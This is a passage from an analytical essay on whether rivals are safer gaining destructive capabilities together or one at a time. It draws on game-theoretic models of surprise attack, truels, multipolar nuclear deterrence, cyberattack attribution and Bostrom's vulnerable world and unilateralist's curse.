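This qualifies the idea that rivals are safest when they gain power in small, equal steps. Small steps reduce the motive for preventive attack, but they may also keep both sides in the intermediate range for longer, whereas rivals that jump together from weak weapons to extremely destructive ones skip that range.

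### When great destruction fails to deter

Destructive power alone does not get rivals out of danger. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that as arsenals become very large, the difference between being struck first and fighting simultaneously shrinks to its minimum. Suppose both sides keep nuclear weapons at a few exposed bases, with payoffs of 6 for a surprise attacker, −40 for its victim and −30 for each side in a simultaneous attack. Peace is still possible under full information, since 6 is less than 10. But F + (W − S) is now 16, which is worse than with intermediate arms. Wohlstetter made the same point in another form when he wrote about vulnerable retaliatory forces.

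Schelling compares such a balance to the Old West revolver known as the "equalizer", which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. But he also shows how equal increases in numbers can help deter attack. Suppose that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one missile on the ground. To leave its victim with no more than about 100 missiles, an attacker must fire 200 at a force of 200, 800 at a force of 400 and 2,400 at a force of 800. If both sides have 200, an all-out first strike leaves about 100 survivors, and if both have 800, it leaves about 400. The result depends on the weapon, however. If each missile carried three warheads, 200 missiles fired at 200 would leave only about 25. Schelling thought the example too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.

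Another assumption is that a surprise attack always leads to war. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) instead lets the defender choose between fighting and giving way. A greater risk of nuclear escalation then makes war worse for both sides, so the defender may become unwilling to fight. In some cases, the defender's threat to resist is credible only if it has stronger conventional forces than it would need without nuclear weapons.

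Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar result for rivals who dispute a territory. Each can challenge the other by occupying part of it, and war follows if both do so, or if one does and the other refuses to concede. When war becomes more damaging, each side will give up more to avoid it, so challenges become more profitable. In an earlier draft, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) explain that this raises the risk of conflict at first, but that once war is very damaging, further increases in damage discourage challenges. In their model, rivals take risks because they expect each other to back down, whereas in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model they attack out of fear. Both models predict a dangerous middle range of destructive power, which makes it more plausible that the range is real, though neither shows where a particular weapon would fall.

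### Unequal strength can sometimes help

Under full information, strengthening one side makes peace harder to keep, because that side then has more to gain from attacking. Under strategic risk, it can also make both sides less inclined to attack. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker one gains little by striking first, since it will probably lose anyway.

For unequal groups A and B, each of which must value peace more than a surprise attack, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition becomes

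(V − F_A)(V − F_B) > (W_A − S_A)(W_B − S_B)

With the intermediate arms from the table, the left side is 3 × 3 = 9 and the right side is 4 × 4 = 16, so peace fails. Suppose instead A has more arms and B has fewer, giving A payoffs of 8, 6 and 5 and B payoffs of 1, −2 and −4. The left side becomes 2 × 9 = 18 and the right side 1 × 2 = 2, so peace can last. But if B became so weak that A could expect more than 10 from a surprise attack, A would attack out of greed. Peace therefore also requires the weaker side to keep enough arms to make conquest unattractive.

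A new weapon that makes unequal rivals equal can therefore be dangerous even if nobody foresees it. In Bas and Coe's model, surprise removes the motive for preventive war, and peace follows once both sides have the weapon. But if the weapon puts them in the intermediate range, rivals that could tolerate being unequal may come to fear each other.

### Why a shield can make its owner more dangerous

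Defensive weapons can protect an aggressor against retaliation, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) point out in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*. Under full information, a shield on one side always makes peace harder to sustain. The United States took a different view of the missile defence system that President George W. Bush began to deploy in 2002. It maintained that such systems did not threaten stability because they only reduced the damage from an incoming strike.

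Under strategic risk, a shield also reassures its owner, who has less need to strike early. But it reduces this preemptive motive only by softening the opening blow, while it protects an aggressor for as long as the war lasts. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a shield reduces its owner's losses by 0.1 in every period of open war. If the owner starts the war, protection in later periods is worth 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to it. Suppose also that the shield reduces a rival's gain from surprise by 0.1, and that the victim of a surprise attack is 1 worse off than if both sides had attacked at the same time. By Chassang and Padró i Miquel's formula, the shield then helps peace only if it reduces its owner's losses in a surprise attack by more than 0.99, almost ten times the reduction in any other period of war.

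They do not consider what happens when both sides get the shield at the same time. Applying their method to that case lowers the hurdle from 0.99 to 0.90. Giving both sides the shield at once is therefore somewhat safer than giving it to only one, but most shields would still do harm in this example.

A defensive alliance can discourage attack better than equal increases in destructive power, because an ally can promise to help only if its partner is the victim of a surprise attack. This promise makes waiting less frightening without protecting an aggressor, but it works only if the ally can tell who attacked first.

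### Not knowing who would win

When rivals suddenly gain destructive power together, their old estimates of relative strength can become useless, even if they had known fairly well what a war would bring. Rivals who then disagree about who would win may fail to settle their dispute and go to war, as Russia and Japan did in 1904.

Fearon gives three reasons why such estimates can conflict. Leaders may think too highly of their own soldiers. Military analysts with the same facts may draw different conclusions about a complicated technology. Or one side may know something the other does not, such as its war plans or how well trained its troops are. Only private knowledge explains how rational leaders could disagree, but Fearon suspects that mistakes about complicated matters may be the more important cause. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign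 that their own side was less likely to win, although they often revised their views of the rival's willingness to fight.

If a supplier openly gives both sides the same missile, each knows what hardware the other has. But neither knows where the other will hide its missiles or how well its crews will use them. Such doubts can also increase the fear of surprise attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that their results are much the same whether the groups are unsure about the benefits of peace or the gains from attacking.

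### When tests and inspections repair this

A public test can settle a disagreement about what a weapon does if the result would hold in war and watching the test does not help a rival defend itself. A nuclear explosion largely meets both conditions, at least as evidence of destructive power, but testing a warhead does not show whether the missiles that carry it would survive a first strike. Demonstrating how to cut a rival's communications fails the second condition, because the rival can then repair the weakness.

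A demonstration must also be hard for a weaker state to imitate. Fearon notes that states often meet this requirement by taking real risks, such as mobilising troops, and that a rising state may even seek out a war to prove its strength. After a joint gain, several states may have reason to do so at once.

Inspectors can correct false beliefs about how many weapons each side has, but they may also learn where those weapons are. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which the United States relied for retaliation. An enemy with inspectors at the bases would have known when to attack, whereas knowing only that such damage was possible would have helped it little. In the model, such inspections may raise F and lower S. They are safest when the forces could survive an attack even if the enemy knew where they were, or when inspectors can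 count weapons without learning where they will be in a crisis.

Agreement about relative strength does not remove the motive to strike preemptively. Two sides with intermediate arms may agree that the payoffs from a war would be 7, 3 or −1 and still fear each other, because neither is quite sure what the other will do. To reduce that fear, they have to make a first strike less disastrous for the side that suffers it or make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, so that the rival would be less afraid of surprise and less likely to act on a false alarm. By the same reasoning, it would be safer for a supplier that arms both sides to deliver shelters before missiles.

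## What changes when more than two actors are armed?

When only two rivals are armed, an attacker mainly has to consider how its victim will respond. A third armed state makes attacking alone riskier, because it can turn on an attacker that has used up its weapons on someone else. But it can also join the attack, and a force that could survive an attack by one enemy may not survive an attack by two.

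### Three people with guns

Game theorists use the truel, a duel among three people, to study the danger a lone attacker faces. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) describes a version in which the players are perfect shots and fire in a fixed order. On each turn, a player may shoot one of the others or fire into the air. Each player's first preference is to survive, and the second is for as few opponents as possible to survive.

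In a two-person duel, whoever has the first turn shoots, because otherwise the opponent will. With three players and no limit on the number of rounds, nobody shoots and all three survive, although each would still prefer to be rid of the others. As Flitney and Abbott explain in *Quantum two and three person duels*, a player who kills one opponent becomes the target of the other.

That wish makes two players shoot. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who remarked that a player who passes gives an opponent concerned only with survival no reason to shoot back. Two players who cared only about staying alive could therefore also hold their fire.

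The three-way standoff depends partly on whether the players know which round is the last. If they do, the player with the final turn can kill without fear of retaliation, so the others have reason to shoot earlier. Bossert and colleagues report that with two or more rounds, all the shooting happens in the first or second round and exactly one player survives. But Brams and Kilgour (1998), in *Backward induction is not robust*, find that the players may never shoot, even if the truel is certain to end at some point, as long as they know of no upper limit on the number of rounds. For states, the equivalent of a known last round might be a date after which no rival could strike back.

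States don't take turns, however. Bossert and colleagues find that if all three players fire simultaneously over a fixed number of rounds greater than one, nobody survives in equilibrium. In the simplest pattern, the first player shoots the second, the second shoots the third, and the third shoots the first. They would all do better to agree not to shoot, and if they could enforce such an agreement, no group of players could be sure of doing better by breaking it. Even if they couldn't enforce it, they would have a reason to keep it, because if one player breaks it and kills another, the two survivors shoot each other in the next round.

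### Four and five people with guns

*Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) covers contests among any number of players but leaves for future work the version in which players may pass. The following extension is therefore a new calculation. It keeps the perfect shots, the fixed order, the unlimited rounds and the players' preferences, and it assumes that anyone who shoots picks a victim at random.

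| Players | What follows if one of them shoots | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No opponent is left | The first to move shoots |
| 3 | The remaining opponent kills the shooter | Nobody shoots |
| 4 | Three are left, and they hold their fire | The first to move shoots, then the shooting stops |
| 5 | Four are left, and the next to move kills one of the other three | Everyone can hold fire |

With four players, shooting is safe because it leaves the three-way standoff. With five, it leaves a dangerous group of four, in which the shooter has a one in three chance of being the next victim, so passing is safer if nobody else is going to shoot. The pattern continues to alternate, so six players shoot and seven can hold their fire. Stability therefore doesn't rise or fall steadily as the number of players grows.

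Peace among five is less secure than peace among three. If each of the five expects the next player to shoot, a player who shoots immediately survives with probability 2/3. A player who passes has to survive two shots by others, which happens with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. All five therefore prefer to shoot, just as two groups that both want peace may attack out of fear. The danger disappears if survivors always aim at whoever shot last, because any shooter then expects to die. This works only if they can tell who fired.

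Handing out the guns one at a time is much worse in this game than handing them out all at once. The first player to get one can shoot all the others at no risk before they are armed, and prefers to do so, which leaves one survivor however many players there were. If everyone gets a gun at once, all three survive in a group of three, three survive in a group of four, and all five can survive in a group of five. The game exaggerates the danger of a monopoly because the players lose nothing by killing, whereas attackers in real wars suffer losses. The more useful result seems to be that adding one armed actor to a stable group can upset it, and adding another can make it stable again.

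### When the players are unequal

When three actors are armed, being the best shot can be a disadvantage. In Flitney and Abbott's example, Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob two thirds of the time and Charles always. They fire in that order until one is left. Bob and Charles each see the other as the greater danger, so they aim at each other. Alice does best to fire into the air until one of them is dead, which gives her the first shot at the survivor.

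If she does, Alice has a 25/63 chance of winning, or about 40%, compared with about 38% for Bob and 22% for Charles. If she began by shooting at Charles, her chance would fall to about 31%. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises a 1997 article in which Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams regarded the weakness of the best marksman as one of the more robust findings about truels. However, *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* presents an equilibrium in which the strongest player survives most often.

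A weak state may gain by standing aside from a short exchange between stronger rivals, but it should not count on gaining from a long war in which armies gradually wear one another down. *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, a study motivated by the war in Syria, models such wars and finds that, for any number of players, they end in the annihilation of everyone unless one player is strong enough to win whatever the others do.

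If all states get a new weapon at once but it helps one of them most, the truel suggests that the others may prefer to target that state. If states get the weapon one at a time, the first to get it stands out even more, but the others do not yet have the means to punish it.

### First strikes by coalitions

Unlike the victim of a perfect shot, a state hit by a nuclear attack may still be able to retaliate. States can also form coalitions, which adds to the wars each has to worry about. With two states, there are two possible wars, since either can attack the other. With three, there are twelve: six in which one state attacks another, three in which two attack the third, and three in which one attacks the other two together. Counting every possible coalition gives 50 for four states and 180 for five.

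The military analyst Jerome Bracken used these twelve wars to study nuclear stability. In *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998), he wrote that the effect of additional armed sides was not well understood. His framework has three armed sides and one unarmed side. Each has something to lose and may have defences. Sixteen numbers describe their resources and how well their weapons and defences work. Bracken uses these numbers to calculate an incentive to strike and an incentive to preempt, which resemble the predatory and preemptive motives in the model of two armed groups.

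Defences have different effects when three sides are armed. Suppose A and B could each fire 1,000 warheads in retaliation, while C has only 50 in all. A and B each build a shield that can stop 100 warheads. Either could still land 900 on the other, so the shields barely weaken deterrence between them. But C can no longer hurt A or B by striking first. Bracken found that shields like these, large compared with the smallest force but small compared with the two largest, were stabilising in the cases he examined.

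In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) reached a similar conclusion about actual nuclear powers. They calculated how strongly each major nuclear country, in every possible coalition, was tempted to attack preemptively, based on its offensive weapons, how many of these were vulnerable, its defences and the national assets at stake. When they considered only the United States and Russia, small to medium defences on both sides usually reduced stability, but the same defences increased it when they added the other nuclear powers.

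This is consistent with the earlier finding that a shield can make its owner more dangerous. Best and Bracken also found that the shields increased the American and Russian incentives to preempt, but the other countries' incentives fell by more, so the combined incentive across all coalitions went down. The combined incentive can fall even as the most destructive war becomes more tempting. In the example, C has also lost its ability to retaliate, so A and B have less to fear if they attack it. Whether the shields make the world safer depends on how much weight each possible war is given, and a war between the two largest powers surely deserves more than most.

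Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Worldwide Nuclear Coalition Games*, likewise valued nuclear forces by considering the incentives to form coalitions. All these calculations describe a fixed set of forces at one moment, so they do not directly compare different orders of arming, but analysts can apply them to each stage. If three states get a weapon in turn, every stage has to be safe, including those with only one or two armed states. If they get it together, only the last stage has to be safe, but if it is not, nobody has had a chance to discover the problem while fewer states were armed.

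### Deterring two challengers

A country with two nuclear rivals may not have to fight both. Astorino-Courtois (2021) argues in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence* that a third major power leaves the basic logic of deterrence intact but creates new kinds of problem. A conflict over Taiwan might involve only the United States and China, or Russia might watch for an opportunity to join. Russia might also pursue a separate conflict over Ukraine at the same time, in which case the United States would also have to keep China and Russia from coordinating. Astorino-Courtois warns that if American planners treat every dispute as a conflict among all three, they may provoke the escalation they want to avoid.

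In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) distinguishes three cases in which a defender faces two challengers. If the challengers pursue separate disputes, a defender that can deter the one that is harder to deter can deter the other too. If they act as one, theories about two sides still apply, as they did to the Cold War alliances. Zagare builds a new model for the remaining case, in which one challenger moves only if the other has already upset the status quo.

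The first challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender gives way or resists. If the defender resists, the first challenger can back down or fight, and if it fights, the second challenger decides whether to join in. If the defender gives way, the second challenger can make a demand, and the defender again gives way or resists. In the basic version, all three know one another's preferences.

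Zagare varies how firm the defender is, how determined the first challenger is and how eager the second is, which produces 36 combinations. Under his conditions, the status quo survives in 26 of them. It survives whenever either the defender prefers fighting to giving in to the first challenger or the first challenger would back down if the defender resisted. The second challenger's attitude decides the outcome in only four combinations, where the defender would give way to a serious threat and the first challenger would fight only with help. Zagare concludes that a defender should concentrate on deterring whichever challenger would move first, even if the other is stronger.

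That advice depends on the model's assumption that a firm defender would rather fight both challengers than let the first one win. If the defender would instead fight one challenger but not two, the second challenger decides the outcome. A determined first challenger gets its way if the second is ready to join, and makes no demand if the second will stay out. A state that has planned to fight only one major war at a time may well be such a defender. Zagare acknowledges that it is unclear how well his conclusion would hold up if the assumption were weaker.

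This also affects whether it matters if the challengers gain strength together or in turn. Zagare places the danger zone around the point where a rising challenger draws level with the defender, because neither side's threats are clearly credible or clearly empty then. If two challengers rise in turn, the defender passes through this zone twice and faces one rival each time, but if they rise together, it passes through once and faces both. The difference is small for Zagare's firm defender, but a defender that can face only one challenger at a time is safer if they rise in turn. If the defender gains the new capability too, the challengers may not draw level at all.

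### Can any level of arms keep three rivals stable?

In *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, Cioffi-Revilla (2024) claims that no levels of armaments can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances, which makes the problem two-sided again.

If each state needs to match all the others combined, three or more armed states cannot all have enough weapons. Let S be the total number of weapons held by n armed states. If each has at least as many as the rest put together, adding up these n conditions gives S ≥ (n − 1)S, which is impossible when n is three or more. Two states can satisfy the condition by having equal forces.

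The same requirement can drive an arms race. Suppose each of three states wants 20 missiles plus 60% of its rivals' combined total. Any two of the states could settle at 50 each if the third were absent, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. All three together have no level at which they can settle, because whenever they have equal numbers, each wants at least 20% more than it has.

Alliances cannot always restore a balance that depends on opposing sides having equal arms. If three states have 5, 3 and 2 units of arms, the two weaker states can match the strongest by allying, but no alliance produces equal sides if they have 5, 4 and 3.

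But to deter by punishment, a state needs only a second-strike capability against its enemies, not forces that match theirs. In Schelling's example, each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one missile on the ground. If 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter anyone, and all the states have equal forces, each state needs the following number of missiles to be safe even when all the others fire everything at it.

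| Armed states | Missiles fired at each of the victim's missiles | Share that survives | Missiles each state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/8 | 800 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/16 | 1,600 |

So at some levels of arms, three, four or five states can all deter a joint attack, though the cost rises steeply with the number of states. The cost can rise less if the forces are hard to find. A state with 100 missiles on submarines that nobody can locate still has 100 after an attack, however many enemies it has. If it must be able to punish every attacker separately, it needs more than 100 surviving missiles, but still a fixed number. Cioffi-Revilla's claim therefore seems wrong as a general statement about nuclear deterrence.

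Adding armed states is more likely to reduce stability when they use their weapons to win battles. In Fearon's model of arms races, an attacker needs at least m times the defender's arms to win, so n equally armed states are safe from a joint attack only if n − 1 is less than m. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms, two states can be safe but three cannot. If it needs more than three times as many, four states can be safe. The required ratio depends on the weapon, and weapons that can't be hidden or used to punish an attacker are a poor choice for arming many rivals at once.

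AFSTRAT A5's *Asymmetric Core*, a US Air Force study, applies cooperative game theory to three major nuclear powers surrounded by smaller regional ones. It concludes that the regional powers make every nuclear coalition unstable. In this theory, an arrangement is stable if no group of players could do better by acting together. Without a stable arrangement, states may keep changing partners. But a state that can retaliate against any coalition may not need a permanent alliance, so unstable coalitions do not necessarily lead to an attack.

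The order in which states arm matters. Two states with 200 missiles each are safe from each other. When a third state acquires 200, any two can fire 400 at the remaining one and leave it with only 50. The original pair then have to expand, perhaps while the newcomer is expanding too. States that expect to arm together can plan for three armed states from the start. But a supplier that gives each of them 200 missiles after checking only that every pair is balanced puts all three in danger at once.

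### Two great powers or many?

Long before these models, political scientists debated how the number of great powers affects stability. In 1964, Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows its main rival, watches it constantly and can respond to it by building up its own strength, so it depends little on allies. Among several powers, a state may misjudge who threatens it, leave others to deal with an aggressor or follow an ally into war. Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary in 1914 is a standard example of the last danger.

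Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in the same year. As the number of powers grows, each has more possible partners and more cross-cutting interests, so it is less likely to oppose another state on every issue. Each can also give less attention to any one rival. A state with four rivals can give each an average of only a quarter of its attention. If a quarrel needs sustained attention to grow into a war, more powers should mean fewer wars.

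Waltz thinks concentrated attention prevents mistakes, while Deutsch and Singer think it feeds hostility. Waltz's argument is more persuasive where the main danger is miscalculation, and theirs where it is escalating hostility. Payne (2022), in *Multilateral Deterrence*, gives a reason to take miscalculation seriously with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows all the factors that make deterrence work, and every new nuclear power adds interactions that may go wrong in unfamiliar ways. If several nuclear powers emerged at once, all these interactions would begin before leaders could learn which rivals needed the most attention.

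A state can have nuclear weapons without being a great power, so Waltz could prefer a world with two great powers and still come to favour the spread of nuclear weapons. Zagare cites Waltz's 2012 argument that an Iranian bomb could stabilise relations between hostile states. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker made a more formal case for selective proliferation in 1982. They argued that a conflict between two states is most likely to turn nuclear when only one has nuclear weapons, since the other cannot retaliate. Giving the weapon to a state that faces a nuclear rival could therefore reduce the danger. In their model, the risk of nuclear conflict between any two states falls to zero once every state has nuclear weapons.

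The argument implies that states arming one at a time pass through every dangerous stage, all of which they would skip by arming together. Among five states, the number of pairs in which only one side is armed is four when one state has the weapon, six when two or three have it, four when four have it, and zero when all five do.

The weak point is the assumption that two armed states always deter each other. Zagare's own theory counts against proliferation, and the models of surprise attack show how two armed rivals may fight although both prefer peace. A simple example shows how far the assumption could fail before joint arming became the worse choice. Suppose one of five states gets the weapon now and the others follow one at a time, two years apart. Over the next eight years, there are 40 pair-years in which only one side is armed and 20 in which both are. If all five get the weapon now,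 both sides are armed in all 80 pair-years. If the risks are small and constant over time, joint arming is safer when the risk for a pair with one armed state is more than one and a half times the risk for a pair with two.

The comparison also depends on when the five states receive the weapon together. If they all received it after four years instead, joint arming would be safer as long as pairs with one armed side were more than half as dangerous as pairs with two. This assumes that each pair's risk stays constant, which is unlikely. A pair that has just acquired the weapon is probably more dangerous than one that has had it for years, and joint arming makes all ten pairs new to it at the same time.

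## What if attackers cannot be identified or deterred?

Deterrence by punishment fails if the victim does not know whom to punish or if the attacker does not care about being punished. Radar can usually trace a missile to its launch site, but the victim of a cyberattack may see only damaged computers. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, also becomes harder as more actors gain the means to attack. An attack that only one actor could carry out identifies that actor, but each additional actor with the same capability is another possible suspect.

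### One defender and many suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and only it knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of malicious code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one.

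A defender can be wrong about an attack in three ways. First, it can perceive an attack that never happened. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Second, the defender can miss an attack. For more than a year, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders. Third, the defender can notice an attack and blame the wrong party.

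During the investigation known as Solar Sunrise, the United States nearly blamed Iraq for intrusions it had not carried out. In February 1998, while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors, intruders broke into at least 11 of the Defense Department's unclassified computer systems. Investigators traced them to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which was one of the only gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq. After three weeks, investigators identified the intruders as two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

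Baliga and colleagues write that the United States initially attributed the attacks to Iraq and even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. Hamre was more cautious in his own account. Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, quotes him as saying that after about a week officials believed it was "probably hackers" but could not be sure. On either account, Iraq was suspected largely because it was already quarreling with the United States.

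### How the number of suspects weakens a threat

Suppose the defender knows only that one of n equally likely suspects attacked, so each is guilty with probability 1/n. If it retaliates only against a suspect who is more likely than not to be guilty, it will retaliate when there is one suspect but never when there are two or more. If actors gain the capability to attack one at a time, the defender can therefore deter the first only until the second gains it, after which it can deter neither without other evidence.

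Evidence can keep the threat of retaliation credible as the number of suspects grows. Suppose investigators find code that is ten times as likely to appear if suspect B attacked as if any one of the others did. If all n suspects were equally likely to be guilty beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 10/(10 + n − 1) that B is guilty.

| Suspects | Probability that B is guilty, without the clue | With the clue |
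|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 11 | 9% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |

The defender can act on this clue only if there are at most ten suspects. If 20 states gain the capability one year apart, the defender has ten years in which such clues are good enough, and it can use that time to study how each newcomer operates. If all 20 gain it together, such clues are too weak from the first day.

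Doubt about who was responsible may have protected real attackers. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in an operation later called Titan Rain. Investigators traced it to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

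### Why one aggressor makes the others bolder

In the model, an attacker weighs its gain against how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. If one actor becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that actor more and everyone else less. The others then risk less by attacking, so they attack more often too.

One suspect becoming more aggressive can be enough to protect the others from retaliation. With ten equally aggressive suspects, the clue against B makes it 53% likely that B is guilty. If suspect A starts attacking three times as often as each of the others, that probability falls to 10/21, or 48%, and a defender that needs better than even odds won't retaliate against B. The other eight suspects would be protected in the same way if the clue pointed to them.

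Attackers sometimes try to make their attacks look like someone else's. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it hacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate others, that attacker prefers to imitate those that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

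Baliga and colleagues prove that this mutual encouragement produces only one equilibrium, unlike models in which both peace and war are equilibria. If there were two, one calmer and one more violent, some attacker's rate of attack would rise by the largest proportion between them. That attacker would be at least as suspect after every signal in the more violent equilibrium, so it would face at least as much retaliation and have no reason to attack more. Suspicion depends on how often attackers strike relative to one another. If they all double their rates, none becomes harder to identify, and the defender can be more confident that a signal is not a false alarm.

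This result is mildly reassuring about cases where many actors gain a capability at the same time. Ten such actors will not all start attacking one another merely because each expects the others to attack. But one reckless actor among them will make the other nine more dangerous.

### When better evidence backfires

A defender can safely invest in reducing false alarms. It can also safely invest in detecting more attacks, as long as it identifies the attackers at least as well as before. Baliga and colleagues find that missing an attack can be better for deterrence than detecting it without knowing whom to blame. If teenagers' intrusions look so much like Iraqi ones that the United States hesitates to respond to either, it would deter Iraq better by never noticing the teenagers. This applies only to deterrence, since a defender must notice intruders to shut them out.

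In their main hypothetical example of a harmful improvement, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, it misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. The other half look Saudi. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

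Now suppose Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, an attack that looks Saudi has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against such attacks. Saudi Arabia therefore begins to attack at every opportunity. This lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating against those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

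The ability to find conclusive evidence of an attack can also encourage attacks, because when the defender doesn't find that evidence, it is more inclined to think the alarm is false. In Baliga and colleagues' example, the United States learns that a certain snippet of code appears only in North Korean attacks, and can find it in a quarter of them. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

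A defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating more often after the clearest signals. But it should not commit to retaliating more often after every signal, because that would punish more innocent parties. Wolitzky said in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that a country whose first instinct was always to retaliate against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

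The model treats attackers and the defender as separate actors, but when everyone gains a capability, every actor becomes both. A state that blames the wrong attacker may then provoke a new conflict. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could also limit the damage, because a state hit by mistaken retaliation may not know who hit it and so may not retaliate. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

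### People whom threats do not move

Some people would attack even if they were certain to be caught. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and a little glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

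Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in fundamental ways. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly.

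Even if such people are rare, they could do great damage. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If the bomb were easy enough to make, a few hundred such people could destroy a few hundred cities. Halving their number would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number required could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers would have only about a 7.5% chance of bringing it below the number required. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

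How worrying this is depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such invention is possible. This modest claim is hard to reject, but it doesn't show that any particular capability is too dangerous to share.

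In Bostrom's most general and most troubling remedy, governments would monitor everyone continuously, and a global authority would compel every government to do so. He notes that the monitoring would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output, but that it could help despots suppress rebellion. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

The order in which actors gain a dangerous technology matters here too. The technology may at first require rare skills and equipment, so only workers in certain laboratories can use it for a few years. Screening those workers could reduce the risk while others develop protection. If everyone gains the technology at once, there is no such period.

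### When well-meaning actors can act alone

Actors who want only the common good can also cause harm if any one of them can act without the others' consent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N actors who each estimate the value of some initiative and proceed if it seems positive. If the initiative is really harmful and each actor has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

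P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then goes ahead with probability 16%. With four actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic actor determines the outcome, even though the actors are not biased on average.

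One such initiative is publishing a weapon's design. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Publication can therefore suddenly give everyone a capability that actors had been gaining one at a time, and it becomes more likely with each new holder who could publish.

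Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should share information, hold a vote or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, two actors should each proceed only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and four actors only if they estimate it at 1 or more. Such caution may be easier for actors who gain a capability in turn. The tenth to gain it can see that nine others could have used it and did not, whereas ten who gain it together have to guess what the others think. A similar problem arises when any one actor can block an initiative, so an agreement on restraint that needs everyone's consent also becomes harder to reach with more actors.

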